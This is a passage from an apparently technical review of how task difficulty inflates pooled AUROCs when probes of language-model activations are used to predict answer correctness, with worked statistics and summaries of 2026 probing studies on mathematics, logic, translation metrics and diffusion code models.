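| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one mathematics answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one mathematics answer | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one mathematics answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at least one correct program in five | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

For the first model, a signal recorded during the answer could raise the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.84 just by carrying information that was already in the activations before the answer began. Someone who used only the text baseline might mistake this gain for evidence that the signal contains information about the attempt. In the last two rows, though, a text baseline did better than the probe, so the strictest baseline combines the probe's score with the text features.

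On the tasks it was trained on, a probe looks more accurate than it is, so a second predictor that uses those scores as a feature would learn to rely on them too much. The usual remedy is to divide the training tasks into, say, five parts and score each part with a probe trained on the other four. The probes used before and during the answer should also have the same form and the same training tasks, or a gain may only reflect better training.

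The mathematics answers in the table came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. A second attempt would match the first, apart from small numerical differences, so the question and the model together determine the outcome. A signal recorded during the answer may still be easier to read than the activations before it, but there is no variation between attempts for it to explain.

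### Partial rank correlation

With a single measure of difficulty, a partial correlation is simpler than training two predictors. The researcher ranks the signal x, the outcome y and the difficulty measure d over all tasks, computes Spearman's correlation for each pair, and combines the three:

ρ_xy·d = (ρ_xy − ρ_xd ρ_yd) / √((1 − ρ_xd²)(1 − ρ_yd²)).

The product ρ_xd ρ_yd is the correlation we would expect if signal and outcome were related only through difficulty. If the signal correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, and difficulty correlates at −0.6 with the signal and −0.7 with the outcome, the product is 0.42. The partial correlation is 0.08/√(0.64 × 0.51), or 0.14.

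The formula removes only the part of difficulty's relation to the signal and to the outcome that is linear in the ranks. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. The model solves every easy problem and fails all the others, and the signal is 1 on easy problems and 0 elsewhere. Difficulty fully determines both the signal and the outcome, yet their partial correlation is 1. A straight line through the three levels cannot fit the jump between easy and medium, and it leaves the same errors for the signal as for the outcome.

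### Matching tasks by difficulty

Matching controls for difficulty without fitting a straight line. The researcher pairs each success only with failures at tasks of nearly the same difficulty and computes the AUROC from these pairs. In the example above, no success has a failure at the same level of difficulty, so the AUROC can't be computed, which is better than getting a partial correlation of 1. Matching also discards tasks without a partner, mostly those that are very easy or very hard for the model.

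Grouping tasks into broad bands of difficulty only partly controls for it. Suppose that difficulty is normally distributed, correlates at 0.7 with both signal and outcome, and explains their whole association. Signal and outcome then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the researcher measures difficulty perfectly but only splits the tasks into an easier and a harder half, the average correlation within the halves is still about 0.26. With five equal bands, it falls to about 0.09.

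Errors in the difficulty measure do more damage. In the example of 50 easy and 50 hard problems with success rates of 90 and 10 per cent, but with one attempt each, a signal that only distinguishes easy from hard still has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Matching on correct difficulty labels would reduce it to 0.5. If the labels are wrong for a fifth of the problems of each kind, matching reduces it only to 0.83, because the matched successes still come from easier problems, on average, than the matched failures. Among the problems labelled easy, 97 per cent of those the model solved really are easy, compared with 31 per cent of those it failed.

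### What a noisy difficulty measure leaves behind

Epidemiologists call the association that survives an imperfect control residual confounding. For partial correlations, its size depends on the reliability of the control, which is the share of the measure's variance that reflects the true quantity. Take the same example, in which difficulty correlates at 0.7 with signal and outcome and fully explains their correlation of 0.49 (scoring easier tasks higher so that all the signs are positive). A measure with a reliability of 0.6 correlates at only 0.7 × √0.6 = 0.54 with each of them. The partial correlation is then

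(0.49 − 0.49 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.49 × 0.6) = 0.196/0.706 = 0.28,

although the true value is zero.

| Reliability of the difficulty measure | Partial correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 |

Adding tasks makes the estimate more precise without moving it towards zero. With normally distributed data, a partial correlation of 0.28 would be significant at the 5 per cent level in about half of studies with 50 tasks, about 80 per cent of studies with 100, and nearly all studies with 400.

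Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show how widely this affects the social sciences in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times and controlled for the ratings, sales appeared to predict deaths in 92 per cent of the runs.

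They also found that false positives are most common when reliability is moderate, between about 0.3 and 0.7. They become less common below that range only if the predictor is as unreliable as the difficulty measure, because then neither correlates much with anything. If the researcher knows the signal exactly and only the difficulty measure is poor, the remaining correlation keeps growing as that measure's reliability falls, as the table shows.

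Westfall and Yarkoni recommend using a model that explicitly includes the measurement error. If the reliability is unknown, they suggest repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values. For a single control, this means dividing the product ρ_xd ρ_yd, and each of the squared correlations under the root, by the assumed reliability. In the example, the partial correlation is 0.28 with an assumed reliability of 1, 0.19 with 0.8, zero with 0.6 and −0.24 with 0.5. A researcher who cannot rule out a reliability of 0.6 therefore cannot claim that the signal adds any information about the outcome beyond what difficulty provides.

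If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pass rate over k attempts has a reliability of k/(k + 2), which is 0.6 for three attempts, 0.8 for eight and 0.9 for eighteen. Human ratings are harder to judge because close agreement among teachers about which problems are difficult does not establish how difficult those problems are for the model.

### The pass rate of the other attempts

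When a model has attempted each task several times, the obvious measure of an attempt's difficulty is the pass rate of the other attempts at the same task. This measure scores every failure above every success on that task, so its within-task AUROC is 0 on every mixed task. Bulut shows that with S successes in k attempts, a success gets (S − 1)/(k − 1) and a failure gets S/(k − 1). For four successes in eight attempts, these scores are 3/7 and 4/7.

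Within tasks, the correct reference for a signal is still an AUROC of 0.5, the value for a signal that carries no information. This measure has a within-task AUROC of 0, so if a researcher uses it as the baseline, even an uninformative signal seems far better.

The second error is to give a flexible predictor the measure along with features that identify the task. If its training data includes other attempts at that task, the predictor can learn that a score of 3/7 on this task means success and 4/7 means failure. It then predicts every outcome perfectly, so even an excellent signal can't improve its predictions.

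Splitting the attempts solves both problems. The researcher might use four of the eight attempts only to estimate difficulty and compare signals among the other four, which then all have the same difficulty score. It is also safe to compare only one attempt per task and use the rest only to estimate difficulty, although the estimate is then noisy in the way described above. But a researcher who can record the signal on several attempts can compare attempts within each task, and so doesn't need a difficulty measure for a claim about attempts.

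### Metrics that never saw the translation

Machine translation provides a large test of a question-only baseline. Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks automatic metrics, programs that score translations, by how well their scores agree with human ratings. Several systems translate each source segment, usually a sentence. The segment corresponds to a task and each translation to an attempt, though a metric's score is not an internal signal.

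In early editions, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so the organisers compared metrics only on translations with the same source. Later annotators rated each translation separately, so the organisers could pool them all. They did so in 2021 because they thought grouping by source gave only a partial view. In 2022 they calculated the results with and without grouping, and in 2023 they went back to pooling.

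Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, tested this choice with metrics that could not possibly judge a translation properly. They trained one on earlier human ratings but gave it only the source text, so it could learn which sentences tend to be translated badly and nothing else. For Chinese to English in 2023, Pearson's correlations with the human ratings were:

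| Metric | All translations pooled | Average within segments |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble (trained on human ratings) | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Source text only | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM (based on GPT-4) | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET (trained on human ratings) | 0.396 | 0.364 |
| BLEU (word overlap with a reference translation) | 0.119 | 0.208 |

The source-only metric ranked fourth in the pooled ranking, ahead of widely used metrics that use the translation. It ranked last within segments because it gives every translation of a segment the same score. Its pooled correlation was 0.469 for English to German and 0.334 for Hebrew to English, so the size of the effect depends on the data.

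Four metrics did better than the source-only metric in the pooled ranking, but Perrella and colleagues suspect that they had partly learned the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores had a correlation of 0.750 with those of the source-only metric, higher than their correlation with the human ratings. However, the two metrics had similar designs and training data, as the researchers acknowledge, and even a good metric should correlate with difficulty, because harder sentences get worse translations. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores for long translations are stronger evidence of a shortcut. It almost never gave a score above 0.9 to translations longer than 400 characters, although people rated many of these as perfect or nearly so.

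Because each segment has several translations, we can also check how well a partial correlation would have replaced the within-segment figure. Using the source-only metric as the control, XCOMET-Ensemble has a partial correlation of

(0.650 − 0.750 × 0.540) / √((1 − 0.750²)(1 − 0.540²)) = 0.44,

close to its within-segment average of 0.42. For the other three metrics that beat the source-only one, the partial correlations are 0.41 to 0.44 and the within-segment averages 0.36 to 0.38. The partial correlation removes most of the inflation but is too high in all four cases, as we would expect from an imperfect measure of difficulty. Averaging over segments with few translations each could also account for some of the gap.

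Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping translations by source segment. They concede that this no longer tests whether a metric can tell good translations from bad ones across different sources, and that each correlation then uses only one translation per system.

The official 2023 ranking was less vulnerable than the pooled correlations alone, because it averaged them with a pairwise accuracy. The source-only metric was in the lowest group on pairwise accuracy for all three language pairs, and it came 32nd of 35 overall. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (2024), the report on the following year's task, describes a switch to pairwise accuracy for comparing both whole systems and individual segments.

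The 2024 task also included the source-only metric to check the evaluation itself. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports that metric's results under four scoring methods. Three methods ranked it 25th and gave it exactly the same score as a metric that saw only the reference translation. This must happen if a method compares only translations of the same segment. The fourth method ranked the source-only metric 13th and gave the two metrics different scores, 0.262 and 0.246, so that method must still reward differences between segments. WMT (2025) has since merged the metrics task with the quality estimation task, in which programs score translations without a reference, and now focuses on judging translations in the context of longer texts.

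### More tasks or more attempts

A second attempt at each task supports a claim about attempts better than any number of additional tasks. The next table shows different ways to divide 800 attempts among tasks, assuming that true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard error is for the mean within-task AUROC over the mixed tasks when the signal is unrelated to the outcome.

| Attempts per task | Tasks | Expected mixed tasks | Standard error |
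|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0 | no estimate |
| 2 | 400 | 133 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 200 | 120 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 100 | 78 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 50 | 44 | 0.030 |

Increasing the number of attempts per task from two to four improves precision considerably, but increasing it from eight to sixteen does not improve it further and halves the number of tasks. If the signal works much better on some tasks than on others, four attempts at 200 tasks may be better, because the result depends less on which tasks are in the sample.

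A claim about tasks, such as forecasting which problems the model will fail, is instead better tested with one attempt at each of 800 tasks than with eight attempts at each of 100. Under the same assumption, even a perfect measure of difficulty correlates at only 0.58 with the outcomes of single attempts, compared with 0.89 with pass rates over eight attempts. But the standard error for a weak correlation is about 0.035 with 800 tasks and 0.10 with 100, so the larger number of tasks more than makes up for the noisier outcomes.

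A researcher with a large set of single attempts can use it for claims about tasks and rerun a smaller set of tasks several times for claims about attempts. Choosing problems of medium difficulty for the rerun yields more mixed tasks. Bulut selected many of the problems this way, keeping those with one to five successes in six short trial attempts, three by each of two models. As with any selection of mixed tasks, the result then applies only to problems like those selected.

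## What within-problem tests find in language models

Researchers have reported that they can use a language model's activations to predict whether its answer will be right, sometimes within the first few tokens. In 2026 several studies tested such predictions by comparing attempts at the same problem. In this comparison, the signal in the opening tokens of mathematical solutions almost vanished. A moderate signal remained on a logic task, and a stronger one in some finished computer programs. However, simpler measures, such as the wording of the answer or the model's confidence, often predicted correctness about as well.

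### Probes with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95

Bulut reviews four papers whose probes reach AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. None compares its probe with a question-only baseline. According to the review, Joey David (2025) obtained 0.84 from activations at the first four tokens of the answer, with one attempt per problem. Aojie Yuan and colleagues (2026) obtained 0.79 after the first step of reasoning, and Anqi Zhang and colleagues (2025) exceeded 0.9 by probing at points where the model had written an intermediate answer. Lihao Sun and colleagues (2026) found that correct and incorrect attempts diverge late. Zhang's and Sun's papers appeared at conferences, Yuan's at a workshop and David's as a preprint.

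Difficulty could explain some of these results more easily than others. David's data have one attempt per problem, so the AUROC comes entirely from comparing different problems. Zhang's data include both right and wrong intermediate answers from the same attempt, so they would allow a stricter test. Bulut predicts that such a test would make the AUROC much smaller, but has not run it. Yuan's group compared attempts at the same problem, but only with probes of complete attempts. Their smallest effect was 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 if the scores are normally distributed.

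*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, makes a more recent positive claim. Luo, Dahan and Zhu paused a model partway through a solution, had it write a question about its own reasoning, and trained a probe on the activations before and after that question. The probe's Brier score (the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, where lower is better) was 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. But the score depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. If 85 per cent of answers are right, always predicting 85 per cent gives a Brier score of 0.128. The scores alone therefore don't establish that the probe distinguishes hard problems from easy ones, let alone good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

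### A predictor that never reads the attempt

Bulut's preprint measures how high a pooled AUROC can get without any information from the attempt itself. It uses 192,315 public answers to 91,573 problems by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Bulut scored each answer by the pass rate of the model's other answers to the same problem, which gave an AUROC of 0.873 (95 per cent interval 0.870 to 0.876). For 92 per cent of the problems there was only one other answer, so the score usually depended only on whether that answer was right. If every problem had only one other answer, an AUROC of 0.873 would mean that the other answer was right about 75 percentage points more often when the scored answer was right than when it was wrong.

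The same predictor also worked on science questions, with an AUROC of 0.917 for 256 answers by Llama-3.3-70B to each of 64 GPQA questions. This AUROC and the one for mathematics are both within the range that the four probe papers report. Difficulty can therefore produce AUROCs of this size, but it may not have done so in those papers, which used other models and problems.

### The early probe with the problem held fixed

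For a more direct test, Bulut reconstructed David's probe on a public dataset of 256 solutions to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The solutions came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. Bulut ran the saved text through a compressed copy of the model to get the activations. The copy's most likely token matched the original 91 per cent of the time.

After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC, computed from eight solutions per problem, was 0.849 (0.735 to 0.919), close to David's 0.84. For the within-problem test, Bulut used all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures. On these, the same probe's AUROC was 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) with problems weighted by their number of failures, and 0.515 (0.481 to 0.562) with problems weighted by their number of success-failure pairs. The AUROC stayed close to 0.5 at nine later points, up to 512 tokens.

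A probe can easily reach a high pooled AUROC on these data from problem difficulty alone. About 93 per cent of all attempts succeeded, and the 22 problems account for 94 per cent of the failures. A probe that only identifies these problems will therefore score most failures lower than most successes. A predictor based on the pass rate of the other 255 solutions reached 0.981 on the same pooled data, so the probe did not capture all the available information about difficulty.

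The pooled AUROC fell to 0.678 after eight tokens and 0.586 after sixteen. Bulut attributes this to the activations initially carrying information about the problem, which fades as the model writes. This fits the results, but the pooled intervals are wide because the pooled set has only about 70 failures. After sixteen tokens, the interval runs from 0.461 to 0.706.

The within-problem result is more precise. For the first four tokens, it rules out an average AUROC above about 0.53 or 0.56, depending on the weights. However, it covers only one model and linear probes of the most recent tokens. The solutions could also run to about 32,000 tokens, so 512 tokens is still early. A larger model, or a probe that reads much further into a solution, might give a different result.

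Bulut compared a question-only baseline with a predictor that also used summaries of the first 512 tokens. The rules were fixed in advance, but the evidence is much weaker. The comparison used two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. On held-out problems, adding the summaries raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with an interval from −0.054 to +0.167. For a second outcome, whether the model usually solves the problem within 4,096 tokens, the AUROC fell by 0.090 (−0.213 to +0.033).

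These intervals are consistent with no effect, but the first also includes a gain large enough to be useful. The baseline already ranked Gemma's 16 test answers perfectly, so any within-model improvement had to come from Ministral's 17 answers, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76. The summaries are also coarse, recording for instance how much the activations change from token to token, so the test could not find information that only a probe of the full activations would detect.

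### How pooled training can hide a useful signal

A probe can have a within-problem AUROC near 0.5 even when the activations contain information about the attempt. Training may have produced a probe that relies on difficulty and gives too little weight to activations that would distinguish attempts. In a small example with two activations, half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 90 per cent, and half are hard, with a success rate of 10 per cent.

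- The first activation averages 1 on easy problems and −1 on hard ones. It also varies between attempts at the same problem, with a standard deviation of 1, but this variation is unrelated to success.
- The second averages 0.25 for successes and −0.25 for failures on every problem, with a standard deviation of 0.25. On its own it has a within-problem AUROC of 0.92.

A difference-of-means probe weights each activation by its average among successes minus its average among failures. Since 90 per cent of successes come from easy problems, the first activation averages 0.8 among successes and −0.8 among failures, so its weight is 1.6. The second activation's weight is 0.5. Among attempts at the same problem, a success scores on average only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 higher than a failure, while the irrelevant variation in the first activation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.6. The probe's pooled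 AUROC is 0.86, but its within-problem AUROC is only 0.54.

A linear probe that also accounted for the noise in each activation would give the second activation more weight and reach about 0.89 within problems. But these weights are hard to estimate with thousands of activations and a few hundred problems. Researchers often compress the activations first by keeping only the directions of greatest variation, which can discard a small but useful difference between attempts.

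Per-problem centring avoids much of this difficulty. Before training, the researcher subtracts from each activation its average over all attempts at the same problem. In the example, the first activation then has the same average among successes and failures, so its weight is zero and the probe uses only the second. With a linear probe, centring matters only during training, because subtracting a new problem's average would shift the scores of all attempts at that problem by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. The researcher therefore needs several attempts at each training problem, but doesn't need the average for a new one.

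After seeing the main results, Bulut trained a centred probe on some of the 22 problems and tested it on others. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each problem, using some of its attempts to predict the rest. The last three columns give average within-problem AUROCs, weighted by failures:

| Tokens written | Original probe, pooled | Original probe, within problems | Centred probe | Separate probe for each problem |
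|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.476 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 | 0.526 | 0.479 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.519 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 | 0.507 |

Centring did not help at four tokens, so pooled training is probably not the reason the original probe failed there. At 32 tokens the centred probe reached 0.556 (0.522 to 0.588), its highest value at any of the ten points. Shuffling the labels within problems gave averages of up to 0.54, so there is probably a little real information at that point. The separate probes should in principle do at least as well, because each can learn whatever matters for its own problem. At 32 tokens they did worse, probably because each had only 256 attempts to learn from. Their low averages are therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

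The averages also hide three problems on which the separate probes reached AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78 after only four tokens. Together these problems have 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they make up 4 per cent of the weighted average, but they would make up 14 per cent if every problem counted equally. On the first two, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. The centred probe transferred well to both, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.86. On the third, where successes and failures had similar lengths, it scored 0.33, so the pattern separating successes from failures must have differed from that on other problems, which centring cannot correct.

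### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a clearer within-problem signal in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same layers four times. This paper is also a single-author preprint.

In the main task, the model reads a short list of facts and if-then rules and decides whether another statement is true, false or impossible to settle from them. Kirin trained a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of the answer, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. Across questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave those tokens.

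Kirin then tested whether difficulty explained the gap, using 1,164 new questions and a stronger baseline. This baseline combined the token probabilities with six facts about each question, such as the number of steps in the proof. The baseline scored 0.681, the probe 0.683, and the two together 0.734. Adding the probe to the baseline therefore gained 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This interval also depended on how Kirin's code divided the questions for cross-validation, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 random divisions.

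Comparing two answers to the same question gave a clearer result. The probe scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74 per cent of 73 held-out pairs (64 to 83 per cent), compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. The next table includes Kirin's tests on GSM8K and on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an earlier version of the same model. Its within-question figures use all available pairs, each scored by a probe not trained on that question.

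| Test | AUROC across questions | AUROC within questions | 95% interval within questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, first logic set | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.76 | 209 |
| Ouro-RLTT, second logic set | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 to 0.77 | 237 |
| Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 253 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, second logic set | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.46 to 0.67 | 102 |

Kirin calls the last two results unresolved because their intervals include both 0.5 and moderate effects. The signal is still probably weaker on GSM8K than on the second logic set, since the two intervals don't overlap. The result for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is harder to interpret because only 47 per cent of its answers reached a conclusion, and Kirin could read the signal only up to token 32, when the reasoning in many answers had barely begun.

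Kirin's probe distinguished answers to the same question even though it was trained on pooled labels without centring, so pooled training does not always prevent this. Kirin's result could differ from Bulut's because of the task, the model or the way each probe reads the activations. Bulut's probe used the last four tokens, while Kirin's averaged over token positions and combined several layers and all four loops.

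The hidden states may not be necessary for this prediction. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the first 48 tokens chose the correct answer in 75 per cent of the 73 pairs, about as often as the probe. A language model trained to read the same text reached 72 per cent. The words the model has already written therefore seem to contain much of the information the probe uses.

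The signal also had limited practical use. A related probe applied to complete answers picked correct ones more often than chance, but simple features such as length and token probability did about as well. When several finished answers to a question were available, adding the early probe gave no measurable improvement over using their level of agreement alone.

### Finished programs from diffusion models

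Diffusion language models start with a masked sequence and fill in or revise many positions at once over a series of steps. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tested six such models on programming problems, where an attempt succeeds if the program passes its tests. They trained difference-of-means probes on some problems and used them to compare passing with failing attempts at others. At each model's best layer, the within-problem AUROC ranged from about 0.68 for Stable-DiffCoder to 0.82 for LLaDA-flash, which has roughly 102 billion parameters.

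In follow-up experiments with centred activations, they compared the probe with the model's own confidence:

| Model | Mixed problems | Attempts | Probe | Best confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B (diffusion) | 19 | 95 | 0.842 | 0.838 (token entropy) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (writes one token at a time) | 56 | 448 | 0.677 | 0.703 (probability of the text) |

With 19 problems and five attempts at each, chance alone would give the average a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08. The probe's 0.842 is far above 0.5, but its lead of 0.004 over entropy is too small to be meaningful. The figures are somewhat too high because Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same attempts they used to report the AUROC. They acknowledge this, and because of a resampling error they do not treat their intervals as reliable. The paper is a preprint by researchers at a company and at Duke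 University.

These AUROCs are higher than Bulut's and most of Kirin's partly because the task is easier. The follow-up experiments used activations from the final generation step or from the whole finished program, so the probe evaluated a complete answer rather than predicting success from the first few tokens.

In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, Chiu and Liu (2026) probed earlier steps in two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with one attempt per problem. On a task that required structured data as JSON, the pooled AUROC was already 0.78 to 0.80 before either model had filled in any text. A probe on an ordinary language model that had read only the prompt did nearly as well, so they attribute most of this early signal to problem difficulty.

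They also tested whether the signal could help choose among attempts. For each formatting problem, they started five attempts with different random seeds, scored them after one step, and finished only the one with the highest score. The success rate changed by 0.0 per cent for both models. A signal with an AUROC of about 0.8 across problems therefore did not help choose among attempts at the same problem. This result is informative only to the extent that the five seeds led to different outcomes, because selection cannot help when all five attempts succeed or all five fail.

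On mathematics, programming and science questions, the AUROC rose by 0.08 to 0.11 as generation progressed. A problem's difficulty does not change during an attempt, so one explanation is that the activations gradually gain information about the attempt itself. Another is that difficulty becomes easier to detect from the activations once part of the answer has been written. Repeating the seed test at later steps would help distinguish these explanations. Chiu and Liu presented the paper at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 student research workshop.

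### Length, token limits and answers already in the text

Attempts at the same problem can differ in length, and length can predict success. On Kirin's second logic set, the correct answer reached its conclusion later than the incorrect one in 185 of the 237 pairs. The probe chose correctly in 76 per cent of these pairs, but in only 52 per cent of the remaining 52 pairs. It apparently detects from the first 48 tokens that the model will reach a conclusion early. This is information about the individual attempt, but it is narrower than a general signal of whether the reasoning is sound. With only 52 pairs in the second group, the test could have missed a modest additional signal.

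If an attempt cut off by a token limit counts as a failure, any signal that predicts a long attempt will also predict failure, even if the reasoning was correct. Kirin found this problem in an earlier GSM8K test. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 61 per cent of answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94 per cent of the answers from which the program could extract a result were correct. Leaving out unfinished attempts avoids the false failures, but the result then applies only to attempts short enough to finish.

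Bulut's experiments on "breakthroughs" show how much the token limit can matter. Bulut cut a model's solution at various points, let the model continue four times from each, and looked for the first point where at least three continuations succeeded. The model may have just made a decisive discovery at that point, or the remaining work may have become short enough to fit the limit of about 1,000 tokens per continuation. To separate these explanations, Bulut compared each continuation with a fresh start that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of a problem and a model remained a clear case in which the earlier text made the difference.

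On one group of problems, the share that Ministral solved from a fresh start rose from 0 to 79 per cent as the token limit increased from 1,024 to 8,192. Gemma's share stayed at 10 to 12 per cent. A probe that predicts solution length could therefore appear to predict Ministral's success at one limit but do so much less well at another.

However, in the nine cases where Bulut could match the number of tokens exactly, continuing from the earlier text always did better than starting afresh, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. This is probably an overestimate, because Bulut chose these cases for having last-tested continuations that usually succeeded. Still, it suggests that a partly written solution can contain useful information that its first few tokens lack.

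A probe may also find the answer already written in the text. In an earlier version of the logic test, Kirin cut each answer just before the line marked as the final answer. In a later check of 1,557 answers, 56 per cent stated the correct conclusion before that line. The earlier GSM8K test cut the text where the correct number first appeared, so the length of the text depended on whether the answer was right. In both tests the probe could succeed without forecasting anything, and comparing answers to the same question would not have fixed this.

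Kirin's later tests reduce these problems by reading the same number of tokens from every answer, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion, and using the first conclusion as the outcome. The filter missed conclusions written in one format, so 15 answers that should have been excluded remained in the first logic set. Removing them lowered the within-question figure only from 68 to 66 per cent.

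Miglani and colleagues controlled for length and style in another way. They made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared changed versions that passed the tests with versions that failed. DiffuCoder's AUROC was 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another. Differences in length or general style can hardly explain these scores, so the activations seem to contain some information about correctness.

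Even then, the researcher may not be able to use the signal to improve the answer. When Miglani and colleagues shifted DiffuCoder's activations towards the direction associated with passing programs, it solved 14 of 30 tasks, compared with 15 without the shift. Shifting them the opposite way reduced the number solved to five. The direction affects the output, but shifting activations along it does not supply the correction a faulty program needs.

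### Finding the step where an attempt fails

In the October 2026 preprint *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues compare steps within a single attempt, which holds both the problem and the attempt fixed. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 35,854 mathematics problems, with four attempts at nearly all of them.

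A probe trained to predict whether a complete attempt was right had an AUROC across problems of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used only features of the text. Removing the linear effects of difficulty, attempt length and three other variables lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.73 and 0.72. Some effect of difficulty may remain, as with any statistical control. Four attempts per problem would also allow a direct within-problem comparison.

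To define where an attempt failed, the researchers stopped each incorrect solution at various steps and let the model finish it 8 or 16 times, or 4 to 8 times in a smaller collection. They estimated the success rate from each step and defined the failing step as the first one after which the rate never again exceeded 10 per cent. For example, if the model makes a sign error in an otherwise sound solution and builds on it, continuations from before the error often succeed, while those from after it almost never do, so the step with the error is the failing step.

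Some attempts had no such step. In some of these, called capability gaps, the model could not recover even from the start. In others, called near misses, it could still have recovered at the last step tested. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the correctness probe wrongly predicted success for 80 per cent of capability gaps, 82 per cent of attempts with a failing step, and 47 per cent of near misses. A probe that accurately measured difficulty for this model should have made this error least often on capability gaps, so the correctness probe does not simply measure difficulty. However, the labels are imperfect because each continuation had at most 4,096 tokens, whereas the original attempts could have about 16,000. Some capability gaps may only be problems that need a longer solution.

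The researchers then trained other probes to find the failing step and compared them with a rule that always guesses a step the same fraction of the way through the attempt. The rule works fairly well because failing steps tend to come late. For the smaller model, its guess was within two steps of the failing step in 46.9 per cent of 2,289 attempts. A probe trained specifically for this task averaged 46.3 per cent and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. An average of five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 5.0) under one training scheme, but under another the interval for the gain included zero. The only probe tested on the larger model did worse than the rule.

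Step position confounds this comparison, just as problem difficulty confounds a pooled correlation. With the larger model, the correctness probe's predicted chance of success was 3.5 percentage points lower at the failing step than at other steps of the same attempt, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. With the smaller model, comparing only steps at similar positions reduced the difference from 2.1 points to 0.2, and the interval then included zero.

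Noise in the data could hide a stronger signal. A few continuations per step give only a rough success rate, and the researchers usually tested every second step, so they may have labelled the wrong step as the failing one. A technical error also shifted the positions where they read the activations, so about half of the readings for the final step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues think the uncertain labels matter more than this error, and they do not rule out that a better probe could find the failing step.

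## Languages, test suites, models and people as groups

The groups that distort a pooled correlation can be problems, languages, exam questions, models or people. In a study of 15 African languages, pooling created one association and hid another.

### Fifteen African languages

Ogunade wanted to know whether the geometry of a model's activations shows which inputs are worth sending to a larger model. The models did natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ogunade used 600 test examples in each of 15 languages, or 9,000 in all. Here each language counts as a task and each example as one attempt. Ogunade excluded English, French and Swahili because the African benchmark translates examples from the benchmark that supplied the models' training data. One model answered every English test example correctly but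 only 52 per cent of those in the 15 included languages.

The outcome is the gain from using the larger model, meaning the probability it gives to the correct label minus the probability the smaller model gives to it. Ogunade compared this gain with three statistics of the activations:

- Effective rank here is roughly the number of directions that the variation among an example's tokens occupies.
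- Spectral concentration is the share of that variation in the largest direction.
- Angular dispersion is 0 if the activations of all tokens point the same way, and 0.29 for two tokens at right angles. To compute it, one scales each token's activations to length 1, averages them, and subtracts the length of the average from 1.

| Statistic | Between-language share | Pooled correlation with the gain | Within-language correlation |
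|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank, layer 12 | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |
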